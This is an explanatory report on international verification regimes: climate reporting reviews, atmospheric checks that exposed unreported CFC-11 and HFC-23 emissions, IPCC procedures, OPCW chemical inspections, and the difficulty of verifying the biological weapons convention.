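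The number of parties that had submitted their first report had risen to 105 by 27 February 2025, or 78 if the European Union and its members count as one, according to *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025). None of the other 90 parties was on the 1992 treaty's list of industrialised countries. Some of them were not breaking any rule, because the least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose. By the end of September 2025 the total had reached only 110, according to the UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025).

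The UNFCCC's *Technical Reviews Advance Climate Transparency and Reporting Capacity* (2025) says that 225 experts carried out 29 reviews of national climate reports in the first half of 2025, or about eight experts per review, and travelled to the country for 25 of them. By the end of September, reviewers had completed 40 reviews, but the secretariat had published only 11 of the resulting reports, too few for outsiders to judge how good the first round was.

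The secretariat describes the typical findings as areas where a country needs help to report better, and it presents the reviews partly as training. *A First Look* found that many countries had supplied more information than the rules required, especially on climate impacts and adaptation. That is encouraging, but information on adaptation does not make an inventory more accurate. According to EnviroNews Nigeria, after the first 50 reviews the secretariat had scheduled more than 30 others for the first half of 2026. Even if all of them took place on time, about 80 of the 110 reports would have been reviewed by mid-2026, and the second round of reports is due at the end of that year.

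Without penalties, more governments may report honestly, because admitting a weakness has few consequences for them. But a government that prefers not to report also has little reason to change its mind. The first round is consistent with both views.

### Checking the sums against the air

Expert reviewers examine a country's calculations, but the atmosphere offers a separate check. Instruments on towers and mountains measure the concentration of a gas, and scientists use weather models to work out where the air came from. In simplified form, they solve

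y = Hx + b

where y is the measured concentrations, x is the unknown emissions from each area, b is the concentration already in the incoming air, and H describes how much of each area's emissions the wind carries to each instrument. There are usually many more areas than instruments, so scientists begin with a first estimate of x and adjust it until it fits the measurements. That first estimate often comes from an inventory. With few instruments, the answer may stay close to it, and apparent agreement then proves little.

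The method works best for synthetic gases that have almost no natural sources, and atmospheric scientists used it to detect illegal production of one such gas, the banned CFC-11. Britain publishes such comparisons alongside its inventory. They indicated that the country was emitting less HFC-134a, a refrigerant used in car air conditioning, than it had reported, and the inventory's compilers revised their assumptions.

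Methane from oil and gas has produced a larger disagreement. In 2018 Ramón Alvarez and colleagues estimated in *Science* that the American industry had released about 13 million tonnes in 2015, roughly 60 per cent more than the figure in the official inventory. They suggested that the inventory's methods missed leaks from equipment that was not working normally. An emission factor based on typical valves will be too low if a few broken ones release most of the gas.

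Satellites can find some of these large leaks and trace them to a site. But they can observe a site only when they pass over it under a clear sky, whereas an inventory covers a whole year. Scattered sources such as cows are much harder to measure from space. Carbon dioxide is also much harder to measure, because even a large city typically adds only one or two parts per million to the column of air above it, against a background of more than 420.

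National reports and global climate models sometimes give different figures because they count different things. Countries generally count all the carbon that their managed forests absorb, including through the extra growth caused by higher levels of carbon dioxide in the air. Global climate models treat much of that growth as natural. The resulting gap is several billion tonnes a year worldwide, although neither figure is necessarily wrong. The task force is among those working on it, and the IPCC's *Updates on the Methodology Report on Carbon Dioxide Removal Technologies* (2025) lists the "reconciliation of land use emissions" among its activities.

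Comparing a national inventory with atmospheric estimates seldom settles whether a country has misreported, and no treaty rule lets such an estimate override the inventory. Reviewers can use the comparisons to decide what to examine more closely. The 2019 Refinement expanded the guidance on how to make them.

### Line by line

Governments have a direct say over the wording of the IPCC's assessment reports. Experts and governments first review the drafts in three stages. Delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line and must reach consensus on each line, with the scientists in the room. The chapters behind the summary do not need this line-by-line approval.

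A government cannot easily dismiss a summary it has approved. But, as Velasco and colleagues point out, approval is slow and brings political negotiation into a scientific text, so governments may influence what it emphasises or softens. In Berlin in 2014, for example, delegates removed graphs from the summary on cutting emissions that grouped countries by income. Some governments feared that such groupings would affect how the coming treaty shared out obligations. The graphs remained in the full report, where fewer people would see them.

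Earlier research had found that a few large delegations dominate IPCC approval meetings. *Mapping and quantifying engagement levels of governments in IPCC approval meetings* (Hermansen, 2026) used language-processing software to compare governments' involvement in two topics, carbon management and nature-based solutions, and found that it varied between them. This qualifies the earlier finding, though governments that are active in a meeting don't necessarily change the text.

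Line-by-line approval of the summary does not protect against errors in the chapters. The 2007 report on impacts claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date with no sound scientific basis. The claim came from a campaign group's report, which had relied on a magazine article. It appeared in a regional chapter but not in the summary, so delegates never had to approve it. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010.

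*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) recounts that the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In its August 2010 report, the council judged the assessment process successful overall but found that authors had not properly dealt with some reviewers' comments, including those on the glaciers, and had assigned high confidence to some statements with little evidence. The council recommended stronger control over how authors respond to reviews, clearer rules on sources outside scientific journals, an executive committee and a policy on conflicts of interest.

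The IPCC adopted a conflict of interest policy in 2011. In October 2025 its conflict of interest committee reported one possible conflict, involving a senior member who had received an award. Switzerland and others wanted candidates to declare their interests when they are nominated, not after they are selected, but governments put off the question.

### The volume on the sea

Governments leave the details of inventory methods to specialists but decide which subjects the specialists may cover. The task force is preparing a report on how to count carbon dioxide that people remove from the air or capture at factories and store. The report's original outline, in an IPCC paper, had seven volumes. The seventh covered removing carbon dioxide directly from seawater or other bodies of water, and making the water more alkaline so that it absorbs more of the gas.

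In early 2025, governments accepted the broader outline but postponed the seventh volume, as IISD's *IPCC agrees working group report outlines, no decision on delivery timeline* reports. When they returned to it in Lima in October, Palau, Belgium, France, Germany and others opposed the volume because they doubted that the techniques were effective, legal or safe for the environment. Saudi Arabia replied that the report had to cover every technology that the experts recognised. The legal objection concerned the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea. QUNO (2025), a Quaker office that attended as an observer, considered some of the techniques illegal under the protocol.

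Governments dropped the seventh volume and agreed to hold an expert meeting on the subject. The task force can add to the report during the IPCC's next assessment cycle. Climate Analytics (2025), a policy institute critical of the techniques, welcomed the outcome. Belgium also welcomed it, saying that including the techniques would have sent the wrong signal.

The opponents had reason to worry that an official counting method would make a technique look respectable and encourage governments to claim credit for it. But a method can also show that a technique removes less carbon than its promoters say, and if a country goes ahead without one, reviewers will have no agreed standard for judging its claim. Measurement is also a real problem, because an inventory covers removals within a country's jurisdiction, and treated seawater may drift out of it before absorbing much carbon dioxide. A group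 of specialists could have examined that problem without recommending the technique's use, but governments have so far agreed only to let them hold a meeting.

Work on the other six volumes is going ahead. The IPCC says more than 150 experts are due to take part. Enoki (2026), in *Update from the IPCC Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas inventories (TFI)*, expects a second draft by May 2027. The task force is also writing methods for short-lived pollutants that affect the climate. Both reports are due in 2027.

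### The United States leaves

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the UNFCCC, the IPCC and 64 other international bodies. The country's second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, already under way, took effect on 27 January, as the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) had announced. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) records that the United States gave formal notice of withdrawal from the UNFCCC on 27 February 2026. Withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, so the country remains a party until 27 February 2027. American lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin without a new Senate vote.

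The United States still has to report its emissions until that date, but it failed to submit its inventory in 2025. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal quotes Robbie Andrew of CICERO, a Norwegian climate institute, as saying that outsiders can closely estimate the official carbon dioxide figures as long as the American government keeps publishing detailed energy data. Emissions from farming and land use, and of other gases, are much harder to estimate. Researchers can supply the emission factors in the inventory formula for a missing country, but they still need someone there to publish the activity data.

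The IPCC has no procedure for leaving, because any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part. A government leaves by no longer participating. The United States missed a plenary meeting for the first time in early 2025 and another that October. NASA also cancelled the contract for the office that supported the working group on cutting emissions. American scientists have continued without their government, and 55 people at American institutions are writing the next assessment. The money is harder to replace, since the United States has provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, roughly $67 million, but gave nothing in 2025.

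The remaining governments have been unable to agree on when to publish the next assessment. Many want all three main reports in time for a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the strongest supporters of a later date. They argue that a compressed schedule would shut out experts and officials from developing countries. Vanuatu, Nepal and other poor or vulnerable countries want the reports sooner because they rely on them in negotiations. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four schedules considered in Addis Ababa, of which the fastest would finish in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029.

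Because the IPCC decides by consensus, a few countries can block any schedule. The Addis Ababa meeting was the sixth to end without one. It also ended without an approved budget for 2027. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments approved the budget at an online meeting on 4 December and put off the schedule until they meet in Singapore in March. The IPCC said work could continue on all its planned reports, which include the task force's two methodology reports. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, told *Le Figaro* that this was true, "but under very difficult conditions".

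## How atmospheric scientists found a banned gas still being made

In 2018, measurements of the air exposed a breach of the Montreal Protocol, although such measurements seldom settle whether a country has misreported its greenhouse gases. The 1987 treaty phases out the gases that damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer and harm crops. Its members had agreed to stop making one of those gases, CFC-11, by 2010. Scientists found that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production.

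Emissions fell back by 2019. Similar measurements show far higher emissions of a second gas, HFC-23, than governments report, and the discrepancy has lasted more than a decade.

### Three panels and no inspectors

The protocol requires governments to review its controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the ozone layer and the gases that affect it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers what ultraviolet light does to people, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers how industries use the gases and what could replace them. Governments can also ask for special reports between the regular ones. WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* notes that the scientific panel's chairs bring emerging problems to the governments' meetings.

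Engineers from chemical companies sit on the technology panel's committees because much of the relevant knowledge is commercial. People who run factories know whether a substitute for an ozone-destroying gas will work in a refrigerator and what it will cost. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives these committees much of the credit for how quickly industry stopped using CFCs.

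Engineers may be tempted to protect their employers. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), its latest report on HFC-23, lists the 39 members of the committee that coordinated the work. At least five work for makers of fluorinated chemicals and one for China's environment ministry. The others include academics, consultants and, because the committee also covers inhalers, doctors and drug company staff. This mix makes it hard for any one company to steer a report, although chemical makers may share an interest in playing down emissions from their plants. Governments do worry about conflicts of interest. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) records a warning from Kuwait about them in the task force that estimates how much money the treaty needs.

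The treaty has no inspectorate. Each government reports how much of each gas its country makes, imports and exports, and an Implementation Committee of ten countries looks into possible breaches and recommends what to do. By the end of October 2025, 194 of the 198 parties had sent their figures for 2024. The other four, including Iceland, were in breach for being late. The committee can notice a missing report or a figure above the limit, but it cannot detect production that a government has left out or does not know about.

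### How much gas is missing from the reports

Scientists can estimate global emissions of CFC-11 without anyone's reports, because the gas has no natural source, lasts for decades and spreads around the world. Sunlight destroys it only very slowly, high in the atmosphere. If C is its average concentration and τ its lifetime in years, then

emissions per year = yearly change in C + C/τ

The last term is the amount destroyed each year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used a lifetime of 57.5 years. Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration averaged about 247 parts per trillion and fell by 2.1 a year, so

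emissions = −2.1 + 247/57.5 ≈ 2.2 parts per trillion a year

One part per trillion of CFC-11 in the whole atmosphere weighs about 24,000 tonnes, which makes roughly 53,000 tonnes a year. Most of this came from old insulating foam, which slowly leaks the gas that manufacturers put into it decades ago. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 the concentration was about 230 and fell by only 1.0 a year:

emissions = −1.0 + 230/57.5 = 3.0 parts per trillion a year

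That is about 72,000 tonnes. The concentration was still falling, but too slowly for a gas that nobody was making. Montzka, of NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, and his colleagues used a more detailed model and slightly different years. They estimated emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016, a rise of 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000.

Scientists do not know the lifetime of CFC-11 exactly, but this uncertainty has little effect on the estimated rise in emissions. With a lifetime of 50 years instead of 57.5, the simple calculation adds about 15,000 tonnes to the emissions in each period, while the rise between them changes only from about 19,000 to 18,000 tonnes. A change in the lifetime between the periods, however, could be mistaken for a rise in emissions. If winds in the upper atmosphere had begun to carry less CFC-11 to the heights where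 sunlight destroys it, the concentration would have fallen more slowly without any new emissions.

Montzka and colleagues tested this explanation with two atmospheric models that used the actual weather of those years. They found that changes in the winds could account for part of the slowdown, so emissions might have risen by as little as half of their estimate. But when they held emissions constant after 2012, the modelled concentration fell faster than the real one.

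### Ruling out an innocent explanation

A rise of 13,000 tonnes is only about two and a half times its uncertainty, so the other evidence mattered. Most emissions occur in the northern hemisphere, and air takes many months to mix across the equator, so a new northern source increases the difference in concentration between the hemispheres. That difference grew by 50 per cent after 2012, but it did not grow in any model run with constant emissions.

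Measurements at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia. In autumn, winds carry polluted air from Asia to the observatory. Two industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts had risen and fallen together in that air since at least 2009. Montzka and colleagues found that CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them after 2012.

The scientists concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it, because neither old stocks nor accidental production seemed to explain the measurements. In 2008 the world's foams and equipment held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11, and some escapes when buildings are demolished. But to explain the measurements, the share escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. Emissions should also have risen first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American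 emissions had fallen. The scientists thought that factories could produce only small amounts by accident. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist who was not involved in the study, told the Associated Press (2018) that it was "rogue production" and would threaten the recovery of the ozone layer if it continued.

EFCTC, an association of fluorocarbon manufacturers, replied that the extra emissions added only about 1 per cent to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly affect the ozone layer's recovery. Montzka and colleagues calculated that the emissions had slowed the decline in chlorine in the lower atmosphere by about 22 per cent. Both figures can be right, because the first measures the amount of chlorine and the second measures how fast it is falling. The manufacturers' figure is more reassuring if the emissions soon stop, but in 2018 the manufacturers had no way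 of knowing that this would happen.

### Shandong and Hebei

Mauna Loa is too far from Asia to show which country the gas came from. In 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues reported in *Nature* on measurements from two closer stations, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan. These stations take readings many times a day, so scientists can see the concentration jump when the wind brings air from a particular industrial region. Rigby's team used the readings to estimate emissions, with the method scientists use to check greenhouse gas inventories.

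Researchers found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more of the banned gas in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase accounted for roughly half of the global rise and came mostly from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The team found no significant increase in the other regions that stations covered. Nobody has located the source of the rest of the global rise, which could be in parts of China outside the two stations' range or in another country with no station downwind.

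The technology panel, meanwhile, investigated what the CFC-11 was being used for, and in 2019 it concluded that the most likely use was insulating foam. Manufacturers mix the liquid into plastic, where it boils and forms bubbles. Some of the gas escapes at the factory, but most stays in the foam for decades. Illegal production must therefore have been several times larger than the extra emissions, and the panel estimated it at roughly 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. The panel needed experts in foam and CFC-11 manufacturing to estimate production from emissions.

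Investigations on the ground also suggested that the gas was being used to make foam. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, said that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11. China's environment ministry inspected more than a thousand businesses and closed some small illegal plants. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province jailed the head of an insulation company that had bought about 850 tonnes of the gas. These cases confirm an illegal trade, but the quantities are tiny compared with the panel's estimate, so either the authorities missed most of the producers or they did not publish what they found.

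Studies in *Nature* in 2021 found that global CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before 2012. Emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes. The 2018 discovery probably did not cause the whole decline. Emissions of two related chemicals, one of them the raw material for CFC-11, had started to fall in the same region one or two years before those of CFC-11, so some producers had probably stopped before the discovery became public. Foam from the banned production may hold up to 112,000 tonnes of additional CFC-11, which will leak out over the coming decades.

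The other governments never formally found China in breach of the treaty, but they got the outcome they wanted, and China did not have to admit fault.

### Late, and only downwind

Independent measurements revealed production that was missing from the reports, but only after more than five years. A single year's figures vary too much to show a change of this size, and secret production of 2,000 or 3,000 tonnes a year might never have been noticeable in the global average.

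The location of the stations was also partly luck. Scientists had put instruments at Gosan and Hateruma for research, and both sites happened to be downwind of the factories. The same plants in a region without such a station would have raised the global average just as much, but governments would have known only that someone was breaking the rules, not who or where.

Governments have been slow to fill the gaps. An advisory committee identified ten regions and locations that need better monitoring, and the treaty's secretariat is examining five of them first, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026). In 2025 governments set aside $100,000 for work in 2026. They also asked the Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries to carry out the protocol, to consider financing some pilot stations.

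Those stations will have to compete for money. The technology panel estimated that the fund needed between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027–2029, including the cost of regional monitoring. Governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

A new station also needs a host country. The secretariat may evaluate a site only if the country agrees to take part, so a government that wants to conceal emissions can decline. Neighbouring countries may be more willing, and scientists have used measurements from a station in South Korea to locate emissions in China.

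### The gas that nobody can account for

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. IISD notes that HFC-23 traps 14,800 times as much heat over 100 years as the same weight of carbon dioxide and lasts for 222 years. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 brought it under the Montreal Protocol, although it does not harm the ozone layer. Since 2020, countries that have ratified the amendment have had to destroy the HFC-23 from their factories "to the extent practicable".

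For 20 years, emissions inferred from air measurements closely matched those expected from the reports. The two diverged in 2015. Factories in a few developing countries were reporting that they destroyed more and more of the gas, but its concentration kept rising as fast as before. By 2019 the difference was 15,000 tonnes, which NRDC, the American environmental group, equates to 222 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

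The gap between reported and atmospheric estimates of HFC-23 emissions has since narrowed but is still very large. For 2024, governments reported that HCFC and HFC production had generated 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 and that 1,003 tonnes had escaped, which implies that factories captured or destroyed about 96 per cent. The technology panel adds other known sources and puts total emissions at 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes. The atmospheric estimate is at least four times as much, at about 14,000 tonnes, give or take 1,000. It is one of the first published results of the scientific panel's 2026 assessment. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the full report.

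*Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of figures by region for 2023.

| Region | HFC-23 emissions inferred from the air, tonnes | Excess over reported emissions, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 | 4,700 |
| North Korea, South Korea and western Japan | 340 | About 300 |
| North-western Europe | 150 | 130 |
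| Australia | 25 | None (30 below the report) |
| Everywhere else | About 8,100 | Unknown |
| World | 14,200 | 11,400–12,800 |

Eastern China accounts for about 40 per cent of the discrepancy, even assuming that all of China's reported emissions came from there. But more than half of the world's emissions come from places where nobody can measure them separately. This is odd, because the countries with at least some regional measurements generate 93 per cent of the HFC-23 that governments report. Factories elsewhere in China, out of range of Gosan, may emit large amounts, or the missing gas may come from the five producing countries without such measurements (Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States) or from a source that nobody has identified.

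The timing suggests a financial motive. Until about 2015, factories in developing countries could earn money by destroying HFC-23 and selling the resulting carbon credits. When that market ended, they lost a reason to run their incinerators. The technology panel pointed out the coincidence to governments in November 2025 but called any link speculative. The measurements cannot show why a factory released its gas.

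At the same meeting, one delegation proposed asking the panels for more detail on the discrepancy in eastern China. Others objected to singling out a region, and governments removed the reference to eastern China. They asked the panels for another update and invited countries to explain their methods voluntarily. Some delegates questioned the point of requesting the same report again. The discrepancy was still a concern a year later in Kigali, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

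### Was CFC-11 an easy case?

The CFC-11 episode may have ended well because production was easy to stop. Foam makers could buy affordable substitutes, few businesses were making the gas, and China had little to lose by closing them. A government would be much less willing to give up a weapon or a valuable technology.

This is a fair account of the protocol as a whole. Governments have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, which would hardly have been possible if industry had found no substitutes. The account fits the illegal trade less well. Foam makers bought CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives, and they were hard to police because they were numerous and often small.

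HFC-23 is a better test of the objection. Only about a dozen countries report producing it, its main known source is a limited number of large chemical plants, and those plants can burn it with equipment many already have. By the sceptic's reasoning, these facts should have made it the easier case, but the discrepancy has lasted since 2015.

Measurements of similar quality led to action within about a year for CFC-11, but governments are still asking for reports on HFC-23. A difference in the rules may explain this. The protocol allowed practically no new production of CFC-11, so any sign of new production pointed to a violation. Factories may legally generate HFC-23 and must destroy it only as far as is practicable, so a high reading downwind does not prove a violation. China may also have had political reasons to act on one gas and not the other, and two gases are too few to settle the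 question.

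## Chemical weapons inspections and the missing biological equivalent

Weapons inspectors face the same difficulty as the scientists who track HFC-23, because many chemicals and most microbes that could be used in weapons also have legal uses. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine could also grow them for a weapon.

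The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 relies on lists of chemicals, an inspectorate and a network of specially tested laboratories for verification. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has none of these. Government experts studied how to verify the BWC in 1992 and 1993, and diplomats then negotiated a verification protocol until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

### What the lists do

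The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on one of the convention's lists, called schedules. The schedules determine what countries have to declare and where inspectors routinely go. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

| Schedule | Type of chemical | Examples | Main limits |
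|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapon agents and close precursors with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | A country may hold one tonne in total, for purposes such as medicine and protection |
| 2 | Chemicals with weapons potential and modest commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ink solvent and mustard gas precursor | Plants declare amounts above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
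| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year and are open to inspection above 200 |

The limits suit a treaty concerned with military use, which takes tonnes of poison gas, but they offer little protection against an assassin, who needs only a few drops.

OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that countries declared, about 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. As with Iraq's nuclear programme, inspectors had more trouble with what a country did not declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017.

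### The board and its 2015 review

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has 25 members. The Director-General appoints them from government nominees, and they serve as individuals. Unlike the IAEA's advisory group on safeguards, the board publishes most of its reports. According to *The Scientific Advisory Board* (2024), a short history, the board's advice helped shape the analytical methods the OPCW's laboratories use. The board also worked on how dilute a Schedule 2 chemical must be before a company can leave it out of a declaration.

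In June 2015 the board endorsed a review of the whole inspection system by one of its temporary working groups (OPCW, *Verification*, 2015). The Director-General agreed with the recommendations but could not carry out all of them himself. For example, the group wanted to add remote and automated monitoring to the list of approved inspection equipment. Member states control that list, so the board's chairman argued for the change before their delegates (Timperley, *Recommendations on verification from the Scientific Advisory Board (SAB)*, 2015).

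His main evidence came from Syria, where fighting kept inspectors away from some sites. At one site near Aleppo in 2013, Syrian staff carried sealed cameras that recorded their position, and the inspectors checked the footage afterwards. The method depended on the inspected country's cooperation, but without it the inspectors would have had no evidence from the site.

### Laboratories that have to pass tests

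If inspectors find a suspicious liquid, other governments need to be able to trust the chemist who identifies it. The OPCW therefore splits a sample between at least two laboratories in different countries, chosen from a network of more than twenty designated laboratories. It also sends them control samples whose contents it knows.

To join the network, a laboratory must pass proficiency tests. The organisers add small amounts of weapon agents, precursors or breakdown products to material such as soil or water. The laboratory has 15 days to identify them and must support each identification with two different techniques. If it misses a chemical, it gets a lower grade, but if it reports one the organisers did not add, it fails. To stay in the network, it must keep taking the tests, and its last three results must include at least two top grades and nothing below the second-highest grade.

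The rule on false identifications is strict because a false alarm could lead to an accusation of using chemical weapons. Using two laboratories reduces the risk further. If each wrongly reported a nerve agent in one out of a hundred clean samples, and their errors were independent, both would do so for the same sample only once in ten thousand. The errors may not be fully independent, however, because the laboratories compare their results with much of the same reference data. Both could have trouble identifying an agent that is missing from it.

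### Adding the Novichok agents

The Soviet Union developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks late in the Cold War. A Russian chemist who had worked on the programme described them publicly in the 1990s, but they were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. In 2012 the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said it had too little information to comment on whether they existed or what their properties were.

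In March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A British woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after coming into contact with the same poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The OPCW collected its own samples, and its designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had made it.

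The convention's general ban already made the attack illegal. But since the agent was not listed in the convention's schedules, countries did not have to declare it, and inspectors had no routine reason to look for it. The Director-General asked the board for advice on new types of nerve agent, and the board replied in July 2018.

The board's role was limited to advising on the chemistry, because only a member state can propose a change to the schedules. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of agents. Russia opposed this at first and proposed its own list of five groups. The OPCW's staff judged that one of the Russian groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and Russia eventually dropped it. In November 2019 the member states adopted both proposals by consensus, and the changes took effect in June 2020. They were the first changes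 to the schedules since the convention entered into force in 1997.

Scientists could advise governments on whether a chemical was toxic enough, and had few enough peaceful uses, to belong on Schedule 1, but they could not make Russia and the United States accept each other's proposals. Agreement was easier because the convention allows changes to the schedules without a full amendment, and because Russia could agree to list the agents without admitting that it had used one.

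After someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, designated laboratories found a nerve agent in his blood and urine. It was similar to the newly listed agents but not itself listed, though the general ban on chemical weapons still covered it.

### The board's work on AI

Software that predicts the properties of molecules could help the OPCW anticipate such gaps, but it could also help someone exploit them. The board recommended a working group on AI, which began on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The European Union and the United States paid for it, and China hosted its second meeting in Shanghai that June.

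The group's report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that AI tools already help chemists plan how to make a molecule. The group worried most about combining such tools with automated laboratories that customers can use remotely. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have looked for signs such as skilled chemists and specialised equipment, so a programme that needed fewer chemists or less equipment would be harder to notice.

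The group also suggested ways for the OPCW to use AI itself. Software could extract data from decades of declarations and flag inconsistencies for an expert to examine. It could also help identify chemicals from the patterns they produce in laboratory instruments. The group wanted designated laboratories to help the OPCW understand such tools, and independent checks of the makers' claims. The proficiency tests offer a model for these checks because the organisers already know what each sample contains.

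The working group, which had a limited term, concluded that AI is changing too quickly for a single assessment to be enough. It asked the OPCW to keep monitoring the subject.

### Why microbes are harder to inspect

Chemical and nuclear inspectors can set limits in tonnes or kilograms because a weapons programme needs a certain amount of material. Living agents multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour, with unlimited food and space, would after a day have

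2^48 ≈ 280 trillion descendants

If a single bacterium doubled 48 times, it would produce about 280 trillion cells, which would weigh some 280 grams at about a trillionth of a gram each. Real cultures stop growing when they run out of food, but a country could still destroy its entire stock before an inspection and grow it again from a frozen vial. Biological inspectors therefore have no equivalent of the IAEA's threshold of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a bomb. Comparing recorded amounts with measured ones would not help them much either, because cells in a culture multiply and die between measurements.

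A biological weapons plant can also be small. Around 2000 an American defence agency bought ordinary commercial equipment and built a germ plant in the Nevada desert to learn what signs such a plant would give off. It produced harmless relatives of the anthrax bacterium. *The New York Times* revealed the project in September 2001.

Permitted and forbidden biological work can look almost the same. The BWC allows countries to keep dangerous microbes for peaceful and protective purposes, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine. NTI (2022), an American foundation that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that telling peaceful biotechnology from offensive work is not straightforward. Chemicals also have dual uses, but a pesticide factory has no plausible peaceful reason to make a tonne of sarin.

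Even a positive sample can be misleading, because anthrax spores, unlike particles of highly enriched uranium, occur in nature and can survive in soil for decades.

### VEREX and its 21 measures

In September 1991 the members of the BWC set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group was open to every member and met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993. Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat, chaired it.

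VEREX's *Report* (1993) describes 21 measures. Inspectors could take twelve of them from outside a site, such as studying scientific publications, collecting trade data or using satellites. They could take the other nine on site, where they might interview staff, examine equipment and medical records, take samples or install instruments. The group judged each measure by six criteria:

- the amount and quality of the information it gave
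- its ability to tell forbidden from permitted work
- its ability to resolve doubts about compliance
- the technology, staff and equipment it needed
- its financial, legal, safety and organisational implications
- its effect on research, industry and commercial secrets

| Measure | What it could contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Watching publications | Clues about where to inspect, with little intrusion | Scientists do not publish everything relevant |
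| Declarations | A baseline for all later checks | A violator would hardly declare forbidden work |
| Satellites | Coverage of large areas | Biological work has no known distinctive appearance from above |
| Aircraft | Possible evidence at an open-air test site | Low chance of detecting violations elsewhere |
| Sampling outside a site | Some value near open-air tests | Low chance of a relevant sample, and possibly very high rates of false results |

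The experts agreed that no single measure could reliably distinguish forbidden from permitted work. They then examined five combinations of measures, including one that joined declarations, information from other countries, satellite images and visual inspection. Some combinations worked better than the same measures used separately. For instance, a declaration that lists two fermentation tanks is much more useful if an inspector can visit the site and find that there are four. But the experts warned that combining measures could not remove some of their limitations and might make them worse.

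Two years later, UN inspectors in Iraq combined trade data, interviews and visits to reveal what none of these could have proved alone. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported many tonnes of the nutrients that bacteria grow on. Hospitals could have used only a small fraction of that, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents. The case is a weaker guide to ordinary inspections, because few countries would accept the powers that the Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq after its defeat.

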